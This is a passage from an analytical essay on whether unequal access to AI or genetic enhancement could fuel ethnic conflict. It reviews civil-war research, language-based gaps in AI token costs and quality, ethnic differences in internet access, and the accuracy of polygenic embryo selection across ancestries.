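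Governments use this counterproductive method partly because they can't do anything more precise. Nepal's police were poorly equipped and untrained in fighting insurgents, and the state had little control over the districts concerned, so it couldn't tell who the rebels were. Sudan relied on Arab militias, which had their own motives and faced no punishment. Leipziger and colleagues judge that seven of the nine states that fitted the grievance account had a relatively weak capacity for coercion. State weakness is central to the opportunity account because it gives rebels room to operate, but in these cases it also led governments to use methods that created more rebels.

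### Concessions and threats

The governments of Georgia, Russia and Bosnia wavered between giving in and holding firm. Georgia rejected the Abkhazians' declaration of independence in 1990, but then agreed to let the Abkhazians, who made up less than a fifth of the region's population, control most seats in its parliament. The deal collapsed as Georgian nationalists fought among themselves, and Georgian troops invaded Abkhazia in August 1992.

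Russia's handling of Chechnya was even less consistent. Boris Yeltsin at first supported the separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev as an ally against the old Soviet elite. When Dudayev declared full independence in November 1991, Yeltsin imposed martial law and sent paratroopers. But the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had ordered the army to stay neutral, and the troops surrendered without a fight. Chechnya then governed itself until Russia invaded in 1994. In Bosnia, Alija Izetbegović agreed in early 1992 to give the country's ethnic communities autonomous territory, but soon withdrew his agreement.

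Partial concessions gave these groups institutions and time to organise, and the threats gave them reasons to use both. All three wars began in collapsing communist states, so the pattern may be less common than three cases out of nine suggests. Leipziger and colleagues cite earlier examples elsewhere, including the 1961 war in Iraqi Kurdistan.

### When the war came first

The Tajiks and Uzbeks of Afghanistan are the clearest exceptions. Their forces took Kabul in 1992 and fought each other for control of the state. When the Taliban captured the city in 1996, both groups retreated north and allied against them. They had lost power because they were losing a war, but in the data they look like two excluded groups starting a rebellion.

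Something similar happened in Congo-Brazzaville, where the Lari/Bakongo belonged to the government until its opponents' militias took the capital in October 1997. Many of the men who fought for them in 1998 had already been in a militia. The defeated Hutu army left Rwanda in 1994 with its weapons and officers, and began raiding across the border within about three months of the genocide's end. The Taliban, who were mainly Pashtun, emerged in 1994 in response to disorder and what they saw as moral decline.

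Iraq is more ambiguous. The Sunni insurgency began by mid-2003, more than a year before the main Sunni party left the cabinet, so Leipziger and colleagues put it among the reversed cases, where violence came before exclusion. But the insurgents fought partly because they feared the Shia majority would dominate the country. The researchers don't count expected exclusion as exclusion, because then any group fighting to keep its power would fit the theory, and no case could count against it. This is a sensible rule for a test, but it leaves out groups that fight because they expect to lose power.

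### How much of the causal claim survives

When Leipziger and colleagues reran the statistical model from the 2013 book without the ambiguous cases, the link between exclusion and war weakened slightly but remained significant. Reverse causation therefore probably explains some of the link, but not all of it. It may also affect the 2011 results, in which six of the 42 onsets were in Afghanistan.

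The study covered only groups that fought, so its nine supporting cases don't show that exclusion leads to war 60 per cent of the time. The researchers can't tell how many other groups protested, suffered repression and never rebelled. One of their two tests was also easy to pass. Almost any response short of sincere and consistent concessions counted as a failure to meet the group's demands, and a group that had won a real share of power would no longer have been in the sample. The evidence that ordinary members protested about exclusion is more informative, because it could easily have been missing.

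Even in the supporting cases, exclusion only partly explains the violence. Nepal's Maoist leaders came from the dominant Hindu groups, although many of their fighters did not. According to several sources the researchers cite, Rwanda's government organised the Banyamulenge rebellion in Zaire.

Rulers also choose which groups to exclude, and the risk of war may influence their choice. Philip Roessler found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa tend to exclude groups they see as a threat, since they would rather risk a distant rebellion than a coup from inside the government. If so, some excluded groups were already dangerous, and the statistics overstate the effect of exclusion. If rulers elsewhere buy off the most dangerous groups with cabinet posts, the statistics understate it. A 2016 study tried to avoid this problem by comparing former British and French colonies, where the colonial powers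 had left different patterns of exclusion, and still found an effect. Leipziger and colleagues aren't convinced, because British rule also strengthened local ethnic leaders, who may affect the risk of war in other ways.

None of this tests whether income gaps cause war, since the 15 case studies are about political exclusion. The best check on whether income gaps came before rebellions is from Cederman and colleagues, who took 286 groups as they stood in 1992 and looked at which ones had rebelled by 2005. The effect of the income gap, measured with 1990 data, was slightly larger than in their main model, while the effect of exclusion was no longer significant. The gaps existed before those rebellions, but both could still have a common cause.

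### Rich members pay, poor members fight

Most of these accounts treat each group as uniformly rich or poor, but Kuhn and Weidmann argue in *Unequal We Fight* that inequality within a group also matters. Much like Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, they reason that rich members can pay for a rebellion and poor members can fight in it. Poor members give up less income, if any, when they join, so recruits are cheaper in an unequal group. Kuhn and Weidmann also expect poor people with little schooling to be easier to win over with propaganda.

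The paper illustrates the argument with the war in Ivory Coast. Both the Baoulé and the northern groups had lost land and political influence under President Laurent Gbagbo, so both had a motive to rebel. Most Baoulé were farmers who owned land suitable for cocoa. Many northerners herded animals or worked for others on plantations in the south, and the gap between rich and poor was wider among them than among the Baoulé. It was the northerners who rebelled in 2002.

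Stewart and others had predicted the opposite, that an economically unequal group would be less united because its poor members would feel closer to poor people in other groups. To find out which effect is stronger, Kuhn and Weidmann used satellite images to estimate inequality within ethnic groups around the world. They divided each group's territory into cells about 10 kilometres wide, left out the cities, divided the light from each cell by its population, and computed a Gini coefficient across each group's cells.

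Their data cover about 7,300 group-years between 1993 and 2010. The predicted chance of conflict in a year is 0.18 per cent for a group at the fifth percentile of internal inequality and 1.5 per cent for one at the ninety-fifth, about eight times as high. Internal inequality had a statistically significant effect only for groups excluded from power. The difference in effect between excluded and included groups was not itself statistically significant, so this result is less certain than the overall effect.

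The measure is rough. In sub-Saharan Africa, where surveys were available, its correlation with inequality in household possessions was only 0.42. The most unequal groups have a Gini of about 0.98, which would mean that a tiny elite had almost all the income. Presumably the figure is so high because many of their villages are dark at night. The state may also hardly reach those villages, which would help rebels for a reason other than inequality. Kuhn and Weidmann also say that their argument isn't strictly causal, because inequality changes too slowly to trigger a war.

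Evidence from Burundi supports Kuhn and Weidmann's account of recruitment more directly. They cite a pilot survey of about 350 civilians and former fighters, in which three quarters of the fighters said they had joined freely, and most had expected some reward in cash or goods. Another study found that recruitment was more common in villages where the rains had failed. People who joined for money may well have had grievances too, but the grievances alone hadn't been enough to make them join.

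### Why richer groups fight

Members of a rich group can feel cheated too. In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), Donald Horowitz observed that prosperous regions usually pay more into the national treasury than they get back, and that people there come to believe they are subsidising everyone else. They may then want to secede. But they have more to lose than a poor group, and some of their members often live and work elsewhere in the country, so they tend to be more cautious about seceding.

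Slovenia and Croatia were the richest republics of Yugoslavia, where a federal fund moved money to poorer regions. Many people in both republics resented this, and both objected to attempts by the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to centralise power. They declared independence on the same day in June 1991. The war in Slovenia lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people, while the war in Croatia went on until 1995 and killed many thousands. Unlike Slovenia, Croatia had a large Serb minority, many of whom took up arms against the new state with help from the Yugoslav army. Wealth helps to explain why both republics wanted to leave Yugoslavia, but not why the war in Croatia was so much deadlier.

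A privileged group that already controls the state can cause a war without rebelling. Juon and Cederman, in *Dominant Nationalism and Civil War*, argue that leaders who believe their own group should dominate the country are more likely to exclude other groups, even when this raises the risk of war. They may also attack members of those groups, as several governments did in the cases above. Poorer groups are then angry at what the dominant group has done to protect its position.

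### Comparison with relatives abroad

People can also compare themselves with members of their own ethnic group in other countries, as a Kurd in Turkey might with Kurds in Iraq. *The grass is always greener on the other side* (Chen, Beardsley and Weidmann, 2025) found that groups richer than all of their kin abroad are much less likely to be in conflict with their own state. Being poorer than kin abroad doesn't appear to make conflict more likely.

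This is somewhat surprising if envy drives rebellion. Perhaps people don't blame their own government for the good fortune of relatives elsewhere, or at least not enough to fight it. Chen and colleagues emphasise the contentment of people who can see relatives doing worse. The study covers ongoing conflicts as well as new ones, so it is also possible that some groups are poorer than their kin because they have spent years at war.

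### War makes the gaps wider

Long wars seem to increase group inequality. In *The Conflict–Inequality Trap*, Dahlum, Nygård and colleagues (2019) studied 120 countries from 1989 onwards. They compared regions because figures for ethnic groups are hard to get over time. Their main measure was infant mortality in the worst region divided by infant mortality in the best. Regional inequality in infant mortality, education and wealth rose with wars that lasted at least five years and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Shorter and less deadly conflicts had no clear effect.

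Fighting usually happens in particular parts of a country, often ones that were already poor, where it destroys clinics and businesses. Infant mortality rose more in the regions with fighting than in others. Governments may also move money from public services to the army, which hurts the groups that depend most on those services. Economic inequality did decline, but only 10 to 15 years after the war ended.

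The long delay creates a problem for the earlier studies. A war that ended in 1983 could still have been lowering a group's income in 1990, but Cederman and colleagues dropped only the groups that were fighting in 1990, so they would have missed this effect. They also controlled for each group's years of peace, which should deal with some of the problem. Dahlum and colleagues suspect that war makes a group poorer and that poverty then makes another war more likely. If so, each effect accounts for part of the correlation.

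### What unequal access would have to change

Suppose the Blues have excellent AI systems and the Greens have poor ones. The grievance account applies only if the Greens know about this difference and blame their government for it. If a foreign company charges more than most Greens can afford, it isn't obvious why they would attack their own government. They would have more reason to blame it if it bought AI tutors that worked only in the Blues' language, or refused licences to Green regions.

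The case studies are about groups shut out of power, so the closest parallel would be a technology that pushed the Greens out of their positions in the state. This could happen if ministries and the army began to promote mainly people with skills that only Blues could learn, or if Blue leaders used AI to govern without Green officials. Unequal access to better homework help is a much weaker parallel. Even if the Greens lost serious influence, they would have to organise and make demands before violence began, and the government could still meet those demands.

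Rising inequality within the Green group would matter too. If AI made a few Greens very rich while many others lost their jobs, the group would have more money for a rebellion and could recruit fighters for less money, even if its average income had not fallen.

In a country already at war, unequal access to AI could be a result of the fighting rather than a cause. Fighting cuts power lines and closes schools, so the group living where it was heaviest would probably be the last to get useful AI.

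## Does access to AI already differ between groups?

Most figures on unequal access to AI compare countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) estimates that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week and that the global South lags far behind the North. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) points to language as one cause. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. AI models learn mostly from internet text, so they learn those languages less well.

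The gaps in access to AI that matter for civil war are those between groups living under the same government, and there is much less evidence about these than about gaps between countries. Most of it concerns language, with a little about race and region and hardly any about religion. Language is a rough guide to religion where the two coincide, as they do for many Sikhs in Punjab.

### Ways of having less

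*Agentic Inequality*, by Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond (revised August 2026), divides AI access into availability, quality and quantity. An agent is available to a person only if someone sells it, the government allows it, it works in a language the person knows, and the person has a working connection, enough money and some digital skills.

Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use other software, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. They expect intelligence and the ability to use other software to matter most for inequality, because intelligence determines which hard tasks an agent can do, and an agent that can't use other software can only advise. Two people with identical agents may therefore benefit unequally. If the land registry is online in the Blues' district but on paper in the Greens', only a Blue's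 agent can file a claim.

Someone with many AI agents can try many approaches to a problem at once. But near-identical agents tend to produce overlapping work, so adding more of them soon achieves little, and a mixed team can do better than a larger uniform one.

They give two reasons why agents differ from earlier tools. First, agents can work without someone operating them. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but the accountant still has to operate it, whereas running a hundred agents is more like managing a hundred employees. Second, agents compete directly with one another. In 2005, a family with slow broadband lost nothing when the neighbours got a faster line, but a tenant whose agent negotiates with the landlord's may pay more because the landlord's agent is better.

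Neither feature is entirely new, since rich people have always been able to hire staff and better lawyers. *Agentic Inequality* acknowledges that societies already tolerate large differences of this kind, and leaves open whether differences in access to AI agents should be held to a stricter standard. The change is mainly in price and scale. A landlord with ten flats would not have hired a professional negotiator for each lease, but may well use an AI agent for all of them.

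The framework doesn't establish which groups have less access to AI. Sharp and his co-authors mention race, class and geography as factors that could interact with unequal access, but they don't try to trace the effects.

### What a sentence costs

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens. A common English word is usually one token. A word in a script that was rare in the tokenizer's training text may break into single characters, or even parts of characters. Companies that build services on these models usually pay by the token, so the same message costs more in some languages than in others. A message split into more tokens also takes longer to process and uses more of the limited number of tokens a model can consider at once.

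Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured this for the languages of India, using 2,009 sentences that translators had put into each language. They compared every language with English, but Hindi is often the better comparison for inequality between groups inside India, because it is the country's largest language and an official language of the central government. The table below gives both comparisons. Its last column shows results for a tokenizer from Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

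| Language | Tokens relative to English (GPT-4o) | Tokens relative to Hindi (GPT-4o) | Tokens relative to Hindi (Sarvam-105B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Assamese | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Kashmiri (Arabic script) | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Punjabi | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Meitei | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Odia | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Santali | 13.7 | 8.7 | 1.4 |

Separatists have fought the Indian state in Assam, Kashmir, Punjab and Manipur, where Meitei is the main language. People there pay more than Hindi speakers for the same service, but the extra cost isn't closely related to the history of conflict. The service costs much more in Odia than in Kashmiri, although Odisha has had no comparable separatist war. It costs by far the most in Santali, the language of one of India's largest indigenous peoples. That figure is for Santali's own script, Ol Chiki, and many people write the language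 in other scripts, which may be cheaper.

Progress on the biggest languages has widened some of these gaps. With the tokenizer of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, Hindi text needed 4.8 times as many tokens as English and Santali 12.8 times, so Santali cost about 2.7 times as much as Hindi. OpenAI's next tokenizer, which GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, cut the figure for Hindi to 1.6 but slightly raised it for Santali, so the cost of Santali relative to Hindi more than tripled.

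The Sarvam column suggests that the gap depends largely on which languages a company decides to include. Sarvam's tokenizer nearly removes the difference between Odia and Hindi, although it does little for Meitei and is relatively worse for Assamese. The choice of model can also matter more than the language. In an example by Arimbur and colleagues, a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month costs about 57,000 rupees in English on GPT-4o, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. On Sarvam's model, the Odia version costs about 5,000. These estimates are based on assumed conversation lengths and don't account for the quality of the answers. All three researchers work for a company with its own tokenizer, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but they published their code and anyone can repeat the counts.

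People who use a free chatbot or pay a flat subscription aren't charged per token. The extra cost of using a minority language falls first on the businesses, schools and public agencies that might build AI tools in that language, and some of them may decide not to.

In Africa, AI sometimes costs more to use in the languages of groups that have held power. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages and found that the median one needs 1.88 times as many tokens as English on GPT-5's tokenizer. Amharic needs 7.4 times as many, mostly because of its script. Amharic was the language of the Ethiopian state for much of the twentieth century, and its speakers had a large share of power. Oromo, the language of Ethiopia's largest ethnic group, uses the Latin alphabet and needs fewer tokens than Amharic. Tigrinya, the language of the region that fought the central government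 from 2020 to 2022, uses the same script as Amharic and is also among the languages that need the most tokens.

Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also need many more tokens than English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that technical teaching material in Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many GPT-4o tokens as in English, compared with 1.56 times for Bengali, which uses a different script.

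### How well the models work

The quality of a model's answers probably matters more to most users than the cost of tokens, and the two are related. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites research on 16 African languages in which models were less accurate in the languages that needed more tokens per word.

*Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in three minority languages of China, all spoken in regions with a history of tension with the central government. On basic tasks such as reading comprehension, translation and arithmetic, the models averaged 47 out of 100 in Uyghur, 44 in Tibetan and 32 in Mongolian. They did worse on questions that drew on each group's language and culture, averaging 39, 32 and 20 respectively.

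The best model was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 68 in Uyghur, 71 in Tibetan and 65 in Mongolian on the basic tasks. The best Chinese model in the test, Qwen3-Max, scored 55, 52 and 39. Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China, so poor availability makes the quality gap worse for a Mongolian speaker in Inner Mongolia.

Li and colleagues don't report scores in Standard Chinese, so their results don't directly measure the gap between these groups and the Han majority. The gap is probably large, because the models were trained on far more Chinese text. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the United Nations panel concluded in July 2026 that the gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages were not narrowing. In its examples from Tigrinya, machine translation changed "smallpox" to "syphilis", and changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides"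 in text telling patients what they had received intravenously.

AI's weaker performance in some languages doesn't always widen the economic gap between groups. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), models did better on average in English than in African languages, though Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Overall results were middling for Hausa and relatively poor for Yoruba. In Nigeria, the mainly Hausa-speaking north is much poorer than the Yoruba south-west, so on this measure the poorer region has the better-served language. Results were also poor for Wolof, but most people in Senegal speak it, so the gap disadvantages the country as a whole more than it divides groups within it.

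Many people who speak a minority language also know the dominant one. A Tibetan who reads Chinese well can use a chatbot in Chinese and get much the same answers as a Han user. The gap is therefore widest for people who know only the minority language, who are often old, rural or poor. Bilingual people can avoid it by using the dominant language. The inequality they face is more cultural than economic, because switching adds to the pressure on their own language, much as in Sudan, where people had to take up Arabic to get ahead.

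### Who uses AI, and who holds back

There seems to be no worldwide count of AI use by ethnic or religious group that researchers could compare with the civil war data. Surveys in rich countries sometimes record race, and they don't always find lower use among disadvantaged groups. In a Pew Research Center survey published in January 2025, 31 per cent of both Black and Hispanic teenagers in the United States had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22 per cent of white teenagers. Those figures are now old, and they cover only one use of one product. The AI company Anthropic reported in January 2026 that use of its Claude models was becoming more even across American states.

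Such counts also miss differences in how far people act on AI advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) tested whether people use AI advice less when they expect someone to review their use of it. In each of 50 rounds, 220 US residents recruited online decided which of 16 things, such as a bear or a bicycle, a blurred picture showed. They then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time. At the end, one round was picked at random, and participants were paid a five-dollar bonus if their final answer in that round was correct.

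Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also go over how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. Nothing else differed, and the comparison didn't affect their pay.

The half of participants who did not expect the review switched to the AI's answer in 44 per cent of rounds. Those who expected it switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their final answers were right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 80.9 per cent for the other half. Almog calculates that the answers they kept instead of the AI's must have been right only about a quarter of the time. They gave up some chance of winning to look less dependent on the AI.

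White participants didn't react to the review, so the effect came from everyone else. Among non-white participants, AI use fell by an additional 9.6 percentage points and accuracy by an additional 4 points, though the evidence for the drop in accuracy is statistically weaker. Asian participants used the AI more than any other group when they didn't expect a review, and less than any other group when they did.

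This is weak evidence for a difference between ethnic groups. Only about 84 participants were non-white, and Almog describes the comparison as exploratory. He also compared men with women and older people with younger ones, and found no difference in either case. Three independent comparisons have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level by luck alone. If the result holds up, equal access to a tool at work would not lead to equal use of it, because some employees would worry more than others about what their manager thinks. That worry would matter less at home, where no manager is watching.

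### Who got the internet

The best evidence that access to a digital technology can vary with an ethnic group's political power is about the internet. *Digital discrimination*, a 2016 paper in *Science* by Weidmann, Benitez Baleato and colleagues, studied whether ethnic groups excluded from government had less internet access. According to DW Akademie, the study covered 500 groups in 118 countries.

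Official statistics usually give internet access only for whole countries, so the researchers counted networks. Every device on the internet uses a numerical address, and providers hold these addresses in blocks. The researchers looked for active blocks of about 256 addresses in traffic that passed through a large Swiss internet provider on 16 days of each year between 2004 and 2012. As a second measure, they used public records of the routes that internet traffic can take. They used a commercial database to find the approximate location of each block, then matched the blocks to maps of where ethnic groups live, much as Cederman and colleagues had done with wealth. They checked their results against known rates of internet access in the provinces of 14 countries, and the two generally agreed well.

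The researchers compared groups only with others in the same country and year. On average, groups excluded from power had a little under half the internet access of groups with a share of power. Excluded groups tend to be poorer and more remote, so the researchers then adjusted for each group's economic development, the ruggedness of its land, its distance from the capital, its roads and how urban it was. The gap shrank but remained large. A group with average access for its country would have had about 60 per cent as much if it had been excluded from power.

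Democracies that excluded a group did no better than other states, but they excluded far fewer people, on average 6 per cent of the population compared with 21 per cent. Over the nine years, the gap in access grew in absolute terms because everybody's access was growing. It shrank slightly as a share of each country's average, so excluded groups were slowly catching up.

Weidmann and colleagues suggest two explanations. Politicians may favour their home regions when handing out anything valuable, or governments may keep a group offline for fear that it will organise. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and some of the gap could come from differences the researchers didn't measure. The network locations are also approximate, and if the database wrongly placed rural networks in the nearest city, some groups would look worse connected than they were.

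They also checked whether excluded groups with better internet access were more likely to use collective violence against the government. They found no significant effect overall, but among poor groups better access was associated with more violence, perhaps because people with few other resources found it easier to organise online. A government that connects a poor and angry group may therefore remove one of its grievances while making rebellion more feasible.

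The precedent applies only partly to AI. In most of the developing countries in the study, the state was the main or only provider of telecommunications. Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, sell the leading AI systems, and they have little reason to care which ethnic group a customer belongs to. But governments still control much of what people need to use these systems, including power lines, mobile licences and what schools buy. They can also cut off access to online chatbots by shutting down the internet. India did this in Kashmir in August 2019 and didn't restore fast mobile service for eighteen months, and most of Tigray had no internet for much of the war there.

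### Falling prices and open models

The gaps may close before they do much harm. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than eighteen months later.

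If prices fall 13-fold a year, even large differences in token costs amount to short delays. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, a service in Odia costs 3.2 times as much as the same service in Hindi, so it would reach the current Hindi price in five to six months. A service in Santali costs 8.7 times as much and would take about ten months. Odia and Santali speakers would remain that far behind as prices fell, but a lag of less than a year is very small compared with the gaps in the civil war data, many of which had lasted for decades.

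This reasoning covers cost but not quality. A lower price doesn't make a model that mistranslates Tigrinya more accurate. Epoch's figure also applies to a fixed level of ability, while the newest and best models can stay expensive.

Open models help with quality because their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model has learned), so other people can adapt the models. A university or a small company can train an open model further on a language the original developer neglected. *Agentic Inequality* cautions that free weights remove only one barrier. Users still need computers to run the model and engineers to adapt it, and richer groups have more of both. Buying access to a company's model over the internet avoids those costs but leaves customers dependent on the company's decisions.

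Lower prices also don't stop some people from having more agents than others. Suppose a Green firm can afford 10 agents and a Blue firm 1,000. If prices fall 13-fold, they can afford 130 and 13,000, and the ratio is the same. Whether this matters depends on the task. One good agent is enough to fill in a tax form, so the gap stops mattering for that task once everybody has one. In a lawsuit or a bidding war, the result depends on how the two sides compare, so the Blue firm may keep its advantage however cheap agents become. Diminishing returns would reduce that advantage, since its last few thousand agents may add very little.

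### Do weaker workers gain the most?

Several experiments have found that AI narrows the gap between good and bad workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled workers gained much more, while the best ones gained little. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time and produced better work, and the gap between strong and weak writers shrank.

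Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment in Kenya, where they gave some small-business owners an AI adviser. Owners whose businesses were already doing well benefited, but those who were struggling did worse than similar owners without the adviser. A support worker can often send a suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to judge which advice suits the business, and weaker owners may lack the judgement to do this.

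In all of these experiments, a person did the job with help from AI. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that the levelling effect would probably not survive if agents took over whole workflows, but there is little direct evidence yet. The effect could become stronger for self-employed people, because their own skill matters less if an agent does nearly all of a task. A shopkeeper who writes badly, for example, could send letters as good as a lawyer's. For employees, the effect could disappear, because a firm whose agent answers customers may not hire the beginners who used to gain most from AI assistance.

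There are some signs that AI is already affecting young workers more than others. Research cited by the United Nations panel found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages, so the result seems to depend on a country's institutions as well as the technology. The panel thinks that AI may narrow skill gaps between people doing the same task while widening the gaps between firms, between regions, and between workers and owners.

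Gaps between regions, and between owners and workers, are more likely to follow group lines. An AI assistant could make every worker in a call centre equally productive, but the Greens would gain nothing if the call centre were in the Blues' city and hired only Blues. If AI agents replace the workers, the savings go to the firm's owners. The experiments compared individual workers, so they can't show which group would gain.

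## Would genetic and neural enhancement divide people along group lines?

Genetic enhancement looks more likely than AI to divide a society permanently, because people can't adopt it later in life and would pass it on to their children. Philosophers have debated this prospect for decades, and companies already sell a weak form of the technology.

### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and usually transfer one embryo at a time. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants:

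score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each *w* is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers estimate these weights from large samples of adults who have given DNA and taken a test. This work is mostly ordinary regression, according to the geneticist Sasha Gusev's post *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* on The Infinitesimal, although companies like to call it AI. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer, and its DNA is not changed.

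NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three American companies. Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight and Nucleus Genomics also predict IQ. Screening can cost up to $50,000, plus thousands more for IVF. Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (2026) reports that Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of IVF. By May 2026, the companies had helped produce dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies.

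Editing embryos could in principle do more than choosing among them, but it is further off. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that is still testing whether it can safely repair disease-causing genes. Raising intelligence would be much harder, because it depends on thousands of variants.

### A gain of a few IQ points

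In September 2026, Nucleus announced that its newest model predicts an average difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. This is the gap between the best embryo and the worst. Parents who didn't select would on average get an average embryo, so the gain from selection is about half as large. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives it as 7.2 points.

The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos is roughly

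15 × *r* × 0.71 × *m*

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *r* is the correlation between the score and ability, measured in siblings. The 0.71 is there because siblings vary less than strangers do: the genetic variance within a family is half that of the population, and the square root of a half is 0.71. Finally, *m* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Nucleus's model explains about 19 per cent of the variation in ability, so *r* is about 0.44 and the formula gives 7.2 points for ten embryos. For three embryos it gives about 4.

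Others put the gain lower. Komando cites an outside analysis that found about 5 IQ points. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev simulated 100,000 families and found a gain of 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. He assumed that the genetic score explained 14 per cent of the variation, which was meant to be the most such a score could ever explain. For comparison, a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

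Newer scores seem to exceed that ceiling, but much of the difference comes from how researchers account for measurement error. The ability test in the UK Biobank, the British database behind most of this work, has thirteen questions and takes a few minutes. One commercial score explains about 13 per cent of the variation between siblings on that test, and about 21 per cent after a correction for the test's unreliability. The correction is reasonable because parents care about ability, not the result of a short quiz.

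The weights can also reflect things other than the biological effects of the child's own genes. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores partly detected genes that happen to be common in well-off ethnic groups. Two embryos from the same parents have the same family background, so a score that relies on it is less accurate when parents use it to choose between them. A twin study, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, traced about half of the predictive power to differences between families. The commercial score loses only about 12 per cent of its effect between siblings, perhaps partly because its makers left out data on years of schooling, which are closely tied to family background. The makers haven't published their full method, so outsiders can't check the score's accuracy.

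All these gains are predictions, because no selected child is old enough for a useful test. The American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus Genomics had overstated the accuracy of its embryo screening, including for IQ, according to the Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus is appealing. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening even for disease, and puts selection for intelligence outside the scope of reproductive medicine. It also notes that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for a ranking to matter much, and that the top-ranked embryo may not implant.

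Embryo selection has progressed more slowly than enthusiasts expected. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote that genetic scores might explain 60 or 70 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability within about a decade, which would let parents gain 15 IQ points for their child by choosing among ten embryos. Twelve years later, companies offer about half that gain.

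### Less accurate for some ancestries

The weights come mostly from the DNA of adults with European ancestry, so the score may predict less well in other populations. A variant in the score often has no effect itself but sits close on the chromosome to one that does, and people usually inherit the two together. In a population with a different history, the two may occur together less often, which makes the variant in the score less predictive. Some variants that matter elsewhere are also too rare in Europe to show up in European data.

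The makers of the commercial score tested it on American children aged nine and ten. The table's last column applies their results to a gain of 7.2 points, assuming that accuracy falls by the same proportion between siblings as between unrelated children.

| Ancestry | Children tested | Effect of the score relative to European Americans | Implied gain from ten embryos (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
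| European American | about 5,700 | 100% | 7.2 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 1,985 | 89% | 6.4 |
| South Asian American | 42 | 88% | 6.3 |
| African American | 1,491 | 66% | 4.8 |
| East Asian American | 136 | 59% | 4.2 |

Only the Hispanic and African American figures are based on enough children to be informative. For East Asian Americans, the true figure could be anywhere from 13 per cent to no loss. Lower accuracy means that the score is worse at ranking one family's embryos, and it is not evidence of lower ability.

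If every American family could use this score on ten embryos for free and did so, white children would gain about 2.4 points more on average than Black children. Equal access would therefore create a small difference between the groups. People in Africa would probably gain even less than African Americans, most of whom have some European ancestors. Florian Privé and colleagues found in 2022 that scores built on British data explained, on average across many traits, only about 18 per cent as much variation among people of Nigerian origin. The gain from selection is proportional to the square root of the variation explained, so their gain would be about 40 per cent of the European gain.

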